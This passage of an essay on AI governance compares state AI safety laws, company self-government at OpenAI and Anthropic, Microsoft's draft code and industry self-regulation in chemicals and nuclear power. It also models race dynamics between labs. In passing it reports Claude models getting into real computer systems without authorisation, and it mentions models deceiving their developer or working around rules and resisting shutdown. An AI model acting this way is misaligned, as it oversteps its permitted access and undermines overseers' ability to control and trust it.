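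A more suggestive side result came from the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories. None of them would write the cheating software. Students who followed the news may have been more scrupulous to begin with, so the memory of the scandal may not be the cause. If it was, they were influenced by a case in which a company paid $30 billion for its conduct because the law gave someone the power to collect it.

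### What two OpenAI directors concluded

Codes and pledges mostly address individuals. OpenAI went further and gave a nonprofit board legal control over a business that had to raise billions from investors. The board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

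In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, a May 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that OpenAI, an unusually serious attempt at self-government, could not withstand the pressure of profit. They concluded that AI would benefit everyone only if governments began to build effective rules.

Both authors had lost the fight they were describing, which is a reason for some caution. The board had also explained its decision badly, and it might have prevailed if it had prepared better and won over the staff. But the episode shows why formal power inside a company can be weaker than it looks. Employees held shares whose value depended on the business, and a rival was ready to hire them. A regulator is harder to defeat this way, because staff who leave for a competitor will be working under the same law.

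By contrast, Leung (2019) argued in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* that companies were better placed than governments to solve the collective problems AI creates, and had the right incentives to do so. After the events of 2023, anyone defending that position must at least explain how a company would keep to its mission when its own investors and staff want something else.

### What binding law adds

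Law can put a well-meaning lab's rivals under the same duty, which no critic can do. Suppose two labs would each lose $20 million by delaying a release for another month of tests. If only one delays, it also loses $200 million in sales to the other. Both might willingly accept the $20 million loss for a safer model but refuse to risk losing the additional $200 million. A law that requires both to test removes that risk.

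Current American state laws are more modest. They impose the same disclosure duty on every large lab but let each one decide how much testing is enough. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to "large frontier developers," companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally.

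Before or at each new release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that violates these requirements, or makes a materially false statement about how it follows its framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

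California's SB 53 requires AI labs to comply with their own safety frameworks. These frameworks used to be voluntary commitments, and a lab that broke one risked some bad publicity. Now the state attorney general can take the lab to court. But the lab still writes its own framework. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, without setting a level of danger at which a lab must stop. A lab can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a lab can be sued for breaking its promises, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague.

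The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Losing control of a model or having it stolen counts only if this causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The episodes in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation would therefore probably not qualify, unless they injured someone or involved the model deceiving Anthropic in a way that greatly raised catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

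SB 53 does more to help outsiders learn from employees. A lab may not prevent certain staff, by contract or otherwise, from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger, and it may not punish them for doing so. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it doesn't extend to a visiting theologian who has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

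New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can add detail to the law without going back to the legislature, while California's equivalent work on definitions ends in recommendations. New York also gives labs only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both states' laws apply to companies headquartered elsewhere. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, notes that the RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so a lab can't avoid it by moving its offices.

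The penalties are the weakest part of both laws. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its sales rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine times the chance of being caught is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. A $1 million cap would not deter such a company from a violation worth $5 million, even if it were certain to be caught. A state lawsuit would also frighten customers and investors, which could cost a company selling shares to the public far more than the fine. But that deterrent depends on reputation, which was supposed to be a weaker tool than law.

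Both laws give states the power to compel disclosure and some new access, but little power to delay or stop anything. Neither requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model.

### Whether law can keep up

The RAISE Act's history partly supports Joanna Shields's complaint that regulation is too slow. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but labs won't have to obey it until a year and a half later. In between, Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then had to suspend them for several weeks to comply with federal export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

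But these cases also count against the objection. The federal government moved quickly because it already had the power, and it stopped the models outright, which neither state law would have allowed. Export controls are a poor substitute for safety law because they are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and may not protect people at home whom a model endangers. Still, creating a legal authority is the slow part, and an official can use it within days once it exists.

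A legislature can also write a law that adapts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, so that the computing threshold used to define the frontier does not become outdated, though the department can only recommend changes. Other laws would need tools that do not exist yet. According to Fortune, AI researchers who wrote to the US government in July 2026 said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to build them. A law ordering labs to slow down together would be of limited use until someone can check that they have done so.

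### Who shapes the law and who benefits

A second worry is that the strongest companies end up writing the rules. The RAISE Act became much milder before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and moved the law closer to California's. The law firm Fisher Phillips called the result "narrower and less punitive" than the bill legislators had passed.

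A weaker bill does not prove that companies weakened it. Hochul's reason is respectable, since similar rules in two large states are easier to follow. Companies did campaign over both laws, but the result matters more here than what they wanted. Both laws still let the labs decide what level of danger is acceptable, and that is the decision most exposed to pressure from the race.

Even so, without a law the companies would write all of the rules and could break them freely. The main danger of a weak law is that it takes the place of a stronger one. Mittelstadt argued that voluntary codes give policymakers a reason not to regulate, and a mild statute could give them a better reason. SB 53 already blocks Californian cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier labs. It also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace both states'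 laws with a weaker law or none at all.

The remaining objection is that regulation protects big companies, because they can afford lawyers and their challengers can't. SB 53's revenue threshold removes much of this problem. A start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of the law, and even one that trains a frontier model mainly has to publish a basic report on it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For companies above the threshold, the cost of publishing documents is trivial compared with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which do far more to keep newcomers out than any duty in either law.

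However, the exemption means that a lab with rich investors and no product can now train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework. New York's original bill defined a large developer by its spending on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. California's legislators admitted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and said that further law might then be necessary.

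Objectors have a better case against the stronger measures that many supporters of law want. Licensing, which Mittelstadt recommends for high-risk systems, would let a state keep a dangerous developer out of the market. But it would also cost newcomers much more than disclosure does, and if only three or four companies could obtain a licence, they would continue to decide what morality AI has.

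## The case for company self-government and market discipline

Licensing depends on the judgment of the officials who grant licences, and most of the people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one work for the labs. This is the first argument of people who would leave restraint mainly to the companies. They also argue that a careful company can set standards for its rivals to copy, that customers, insurers and courts punish a reckless one, and that regulators are slow and can come to serve the industry they regulate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made several of these arguments, although he no longer thinks they are enough.

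### Who knows what to test for

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can burden companies without protecting anyone. People also tend not to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Anthropic has met this problem in its own safety framework. Amodei writes that if a lab fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can rewrite its list within weeks. If Congress had written one in 2023, it might have focused on biological weapons and on models acting against their makers' wishes, which were Anthropic's main worries then. But Amodei's main example of a danger that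 has arrived is the threat that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, posed to computer security.

This is a good reason to let people from the labs help design the tests, but a weaker one to let the labs decide what happens when a model fails. An aircraft maker knows its planes better than any inspector does, but the inspector can still ground them. Amodei now wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

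### Whether rivals copy a careful company

Anthropic's founders have long argued that a safety-minded company does more good at the frontier than outside it. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that Anthropic must be technically and commercially viable to start the "race to the top" it hopes for. If a successful lab adopts a precaution, people at other labs can no longer say that the precaution would ruin them. Those labs' customers and recruits may also ask why they haven't adopted it.

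Amodei gave two examples of self-government in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, at a commercial cost, and it was the first lab to publish a responsible scaling policy, which is Anthropic's name for a safety framework. The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it did little to slow anyone else. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began before Anthropic had released Claude.

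Anthropic's safety framework had more influence. The company published it in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But outsiders also contributed. The testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. The British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to produce frameworks. Anthropic probably made it easier for its rivals to agree, since they could see that a competitor had already published one.

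The labs mostly copied the form of the document. Each lab still chose its own danger levels and how to respond to them, and labs have since loosened some of these promises under competition. A precaution is most likely to spread if it takes little time or money, or if it helps to sell the product. The labs copied the framework but not the delay because a precaution that delays a lab by six months gives its rivals a six-month head start.

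### Why Amodei builds what he fears

In a January essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after governments. He ranked them lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But they control huge data centres and speak to millions of people every day, and he can imagine a company using its chatbot to manipulate its users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, can deal with this.

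He reconciles these fears with running a lab by arguing that nobody can stop the technology. If one company declined to build it, others would do so almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. In his view, people can still influence who builds it and how carefully. He would deny China advanced chips to give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build more safely under laws that bind all their companies.

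But every lab can reason this way. If four companies each expect the other three to go ahead, all four reluctantly join the race, and their expectations come true. Amodei answers that China would go ahead even if the four could agree, so his case depends partly on whether states can restrain one another.

His argument also gives Anthropic a lot to prove. If its rivals would have built the same systems almost as fast without it, the company can't claim much credit for AI's benefits, and its main contribution has to be making the others more careful. But the presence of another strong competitor also gives them a reason to hurry. Anthropic's influence on safety frameworks is the best evidence in its favour, and by his own account such influence is not enough. He wrote in January that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own, and that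 he believed legislation was the only solution.

### What customers, courts and insurers can punish

Markets restrain companies when a failure harms the paying customer and the customer can see it, because caution is then profitable. A business that hands its accounts to an AI model wants the model to follow instructions and report its mistakes, and it will leave a supplier whose model deletes its files. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Anthropic's safety work has made its models more reliable and helped it win business customers.

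Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Leo XIV's encyclical badly underrates markets. Leo treats the economy largely as a means of creating and protecting good jobs, and he distrusts profit and self-interest. Mowshowitz replies that Leo is wrong about where prosperity comes from and that his approach would make everyone poorer, including the people he wants to help. Leo also describes a widening gap between nations, whereas Mowshowitz says global inequality has been falling for some time. If Mowshowitz is right, Leo may also misjudge how much heavy regulation of AI would harm poor countries.

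But Mowshowitz agrees with Leo that market incentives cannot steer AI alone, and an enthusiast for markets can consistently think so. Buyers and sellers bargain over effects on themselves. If a lab sells a model that helps a customer's employee build a weapon, the people the weapon kills had no part in the sale and no chance to demand a safer product. Economists call such effects externalities. Anthropic relies on this argument in explaining its trust, saying it expects AI to have externalities so large that ordinary corporate governance will serve the public badly.

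Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was more than its revenue in the first half of that year, and far more than any penalty in California's or New York's AI safety law. The authors had unusually good evidence, because they could show which books the company had copied. The family of someone who died in an epidemic would have to prove that a model had helped to start it.

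Lawsuits also deter less when the potential harm exceeds the company's value. If a lab worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1 billion, and they have a reason to take a risk that is bad for everyone else.

Insurers could correct some of this before anything went wrong, by inspecting labs and charging careless ones more. But they need data on past losses to set prices, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Some of the industry has instead prepared to stop covering AI harm. Starting in January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Insurers that use these clauses have no reason to inspect labs for that risk.

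### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it did not expect markets to protect the public. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company elect and remove a majority of its directors. The directors oversee the chief executive, so the trustees have indirect influence over everything Anthropic does. For example, they could choose directors who would reward managers for testing a model carefully rather than for releasing it first. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the business. The trustees do not approve models, and Anthropic expects them to focus on extreme events rather than everyday commercial decisions.

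The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic's board picked the first five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees in October, with one seat empty: the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four are distinguished, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Amodei's June essay cites the trust as a check on the company and thanks Shah and Fontaine for their comments on drafts. Thanking them is ordinary courtesy, but it suggests the trustees are closer to management than a regulator would be.

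A vacant seat can change who controls a board. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority. One of the four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Until the trust filled it, Amodei, the chief executive, could break the tie if the six directors split evenly.

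Anthropic also allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by legal scholars who helped design the trust, explains that the required share would rise as the technology grew more powerful. The essay calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and a company that gives unpaid people from outside control of its board has some reason to keep a way to change the arrangement. But Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders therefore couldn't tell how easily stockholders could overrule the trustees, or how much power the trustees had as a result.

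Part of the answer to that question came with the share offering in the autumn of 2026. According to Anthropic's filing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. The buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock that carries votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff tie-breaking votes on some of those matters. Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

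The founders therefore can't remove the trustees on their own, which is a real limit. But the employees' wealth, like the founders', depends on the business. Anthropic's employees have a vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back in 2023.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away up to 98% without losing their say over the Class F share. A founder can therefore become less dependent on Anthropic's share price and still vote. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no such expiry condition, so it could one day be much stronger than it is now.

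This arrangement protects the company from impatient shareholders, but it also takes away most of their power to discipline it. An investor who thinks Anthropic has become reckless can do little except sell. Selling would lower the share price and hurt staff whose wealth is in shares, but the company would still have plenty of cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it. Google contributed about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, about $1 billion. Such suppliers profit when Anthropic buys more computing capacity, so they are unlikely to ask it to slow down.

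### Microsoft's code and OpenAI's proposal

Microsoft has focused on how its models behave. In September 2026 it published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

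The code clearly instructs a model to fail at a task if it can finish only by breaking a rule. This instruction is valuable because Microsoft is giving up something customers want. An AI agent that stops when it is blocked is less useful in that moment than one that finds a way around. But the code has no equivalent instruction for an executive who can meet a launch date only by cutting a test, and Microsoft can rewrite it whenever it likes.

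On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make the main duties in the state laws national and require a government test before the most capable models are released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with the labs, would run the test. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wrote in the proposal that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

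In practice the company would keep the final decision. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, goes through the proposal line by line. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the lab could go ahead without penalty, so the test would be weakest when labs were releasing models fastest. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implied a budget for CAISI of about $100 million a year, less than Anthropic made in sales on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

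Khan acknowledges that the design prevents any single official from censoring a new technology, and that publicity followed by lawsuits may be enough for most harms. She thinks it fails for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo one. She also worries that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while scientists still have no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. The country might then have neither set of rules for some years.

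Her reading is also relevant to the fear that companies will capture their regulators. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the labs, using data the labs supply. She warns that a neutral law based on such measurements could become "an industry regime". Critics of regulation are right that this can happen, but self-government does not solve the problem, because a company that writes its own rules already has what it would gain by capturing a regulator.

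Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published the framework that Amodei's essay describes, in which the government can block a release. So the company that has gone furthest in designing internal checks has also asked for the stronger external check. Anthropic has an interest in this too, since a rule requiring everyone to test would hurt a firm less if it already spends heavily on testing. That interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but it doesn't justify preferring a test that a lab can ignore.

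### The chemical industry's promise

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves, and two American cases had very different results. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. At the end of the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. It required every member to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning. Members reported their own progress, no outsider checked their reports in the early years, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

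Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-member chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

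Joining was not random, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. The comparison would also miss any improvement that Responsible Care prompted among companies outside it. Still, it is hard to find a benefit in these figures. Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even if the programme had not contributed to it. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the group's reputation while leaving the work to others.

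However, in a later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care had cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant and kill its workers, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies working together might be good at preventing failures that hurt themselves, such as the theft of a model, but bad at preventing harm to outsiders.

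### Why nuclear operators policed one another

The second case began on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose business he is endangering.

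In 2010 James Ellis, then the institute's president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that most now went a year without doing so. Stricter government rules and operators' growing experience also contributed to this improvement. The institute has had failures too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither the institute nor government inspectors had noticed. Even so, the institute is among the best examples of an industry policing itself.

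Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* after the condition he thought mattered most, which was that another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also gave the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. After a serious accident, the operators of all other reactors may have to contribute to the compensation, and the maximum is now more than $150 million for each reactor they run. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little reason not to share what they learned.

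A disaster caused by one AI lab would probably lead to strict laws for all of them. Short of a disaster, though, one lab can benefit from another's disgrace, as Anthropic found when its subscriptions surged after its quarrel with the Pentagon. Market discipline works by letting customers leave a bad company for a better one, whereas the nuclear operators helped one another because their customers couldn't leave. So an industry will find it hard to rely on market discipline and self-government at once. The labs do have one advantage, since there are only about five of them, few enough for each to watch the others closely.

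Insurance also gives nuclear operators a reason to seek good grades from the institute. They buy property cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own together, which takes the grades into account in its premiums, so a bad grade costs money even if nothing has gone wrong. AI has no equivalent, but the labs could found one and agree to share each other's losses, which would give each a reason to inspect the rest. They would have to show one another their test results and might need protection from competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, lets its members exchange information about dangers, but it does not grade the members.

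Even with shared fate and an insurer, the institute sometimes needed the government. For years it warned the Philadelphia Electric Company that its Peach Bottom plant was badly run, and the company's managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission discovered that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the company's directors a scathing report. Its criticism was much the same as before, but the shutdown had made it harder to ignore, and the chairman and the president soon left. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies will hire external auditors, is voluntary and gives nobody a power over AI labs comparable to the commission's power to shut down a plant. Anthropic's proposal would create such a power, unlike OpenAI's.

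## How far competition changes what AI companies do

AI labs most need an outside body with power over them if competition makes even the careful ones cut corners. If competition barely affects their conduct, a good board and a watchful public might be enough. Theorists worked out how a race could lead to carelessness years before ChatGPT, and the labs have since made enough public promises for outsiders to check how well the labs have kept them.

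### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, from none (0) to all (1). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine its chance of success, so a winner that took 70% of them has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

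A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. With no enmity, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Each team then takes precautions of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and µ is the highest skill a team can have. When µ is large, skill counts for more than recklessness.

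If enmity (e) and µ are both 1, two teams will each take half the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Dropping a precaution improves a team's chance of winning but may turn a win it would have had anyway into a disaster. With more teams, each has fewer such wins to put at risk. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

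Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 again and µ raised to 2, the formula gives full precautions and no risk if nobody knows anyone's skill. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the chance is about 42%, because the leader's precautions are proportional to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close behind.

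Frontier labs can already see much of what their rivals' models can do, because labs publish test scores and customers can compare models within hours of a release. A law that made labs also reveal the abilities of unreleased models could speed up the race, even if the public had good reasons to want the information.

The model is deliberately crude. In it, one team wins everything, the race ends, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real labs release new AI systems every few months and several earn money at once, so they lose less by falling behind in one round than the model implies. But a real lab that is behind can also cause a disaster.

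### When companies can cooperate

Drug companies also profit from being early, but they don't usually compete by cutting back on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers had made carelessness expensive. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, partly because customers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. AI companies could then end up racing carelessly even if they would all prefer to be careful. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody wants to hold back alone.

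They describe each company's choice with four payoffs. Call them a if both companies take care, b for a company that takes care alone, c for one that cuts corners alone, and d if both cut corners. If p is the chance that the rival takes care, it is rational to take care when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Companies are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more from shared caution (a higher a) or lose less by being cautious alone (a higher b). They are also more likely to cooperate if they would gain less by cheating (a lower c) or if a careless race would be worse for everyone (a lower d). Close competitors find cooperation harder because a small advantage can decide who leads.

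Askell and colleagues expect openness to help, since a company that can see its rival taking care has more reason to do the same. This is compatible with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, which shows a company how fast it must work to keep up. Knowing a rival's precautions helps a company judge whether it can take its own without falling behind. An overseer could publish each company's precautions and keep the abilities of its unreleased models confidential, though in practice it would be hard to describe the precautions without hinting at the abilities.

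They also give reasons for optimism. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward caution and punish cheating, which they can't do in a single contest. Being first also may not matter much, because latecomers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes. They describe their analysis as covering one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

### An invented example

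Imagine two labs, A and B, competing for a prize of 100. If both take care, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. A lab that alone cuts corners wins 80% of the time, but there is a 10% risk of disaster. If both cut corners they are level again, and the risk is 20%. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each lab 50. These are the average payoffs, with A's first:

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
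|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 50, 50 | 13, 67 |
| **A cuts corners** | 67, 13 | 30, 30 |

If only A cuts corners, there is a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and A then has an 80% chance of the prize. A's expected payoff is 72, minus 5 for the 10% chance of losing 50, or 67. B faces the same risk of disaster but has only a 20% chance of the prize if disaster is avoided, so its expected payoff is 18 minus 5, or 13. If both cut corners, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 80%, and each then has an even chance of the prize. Each has an expected payoff of 40, minus 10 for the 20% chance of losing 50, or 30.

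A gains 17 by cutting corners whatever B does, since it gets 67 instead of 50 if B takes care and 30 instead of 13 if B cuts corners. The same is true of B. Both therefore cut corners and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if they both took care. Trust doesn't help, because A would still gain 17 by cutting corners if it were certain that B would take care.

Changing the payoffs helps. If a lab that cut corners alone won only 60% of the time, a lab would do slightly better by taking care, with a payoff of 50 rather than 49 against a careful rival and 31 rather than 30 against a careless one. Taking care would also be the better choice if each lab lost more than 220 in a disaster, instead of 50. But that loss is more than twice the prize, and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

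A penalty works if it costs a careless lab more than 17 on average, which is what the lab gains by being careless. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than 34. If they catch a tenth, it has to be more than 170, which is larger than the whole prize. A regulator with good access to a lab can therefore use modest fines, while one that rarely detects breaches needs fines that a legislature may never approve.

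Now suppose the penalty averages 20 but reaches only A, perhaps because B is in another country. A gets 13 by taking care and 10 by cutting corners, so it takes care. B keeps cutting corners. The risk of disaster falls from 20% to 10%, which greatly benefits everyone else. But A's payoff drops from 30 to 13 while B's rises from 30 to 67, and B wins four times out of five if there is no disaster.

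A lab that binds itself by a promise is in A's position. In this example, the promise makes the public safer but costs the lab's owners money. Someone at the lab could still argue that the promise would eventually leave the public worse off, because the careless lab would then lead the next, more dangerous round. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

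The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, begins with the company's earlier "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training" until the security was strong enough.

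The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. But it lists security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

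The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can do the same. Neither promise covers a close race between several labs in which at least one is careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

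In the example, A now offers to be careful if B is. The offer is reasonable, but A has to know what B is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. An independent body with access to every lab could supply that information, which could strengthen Anthropic's conditional promise even if the body had no power to punish anyone.

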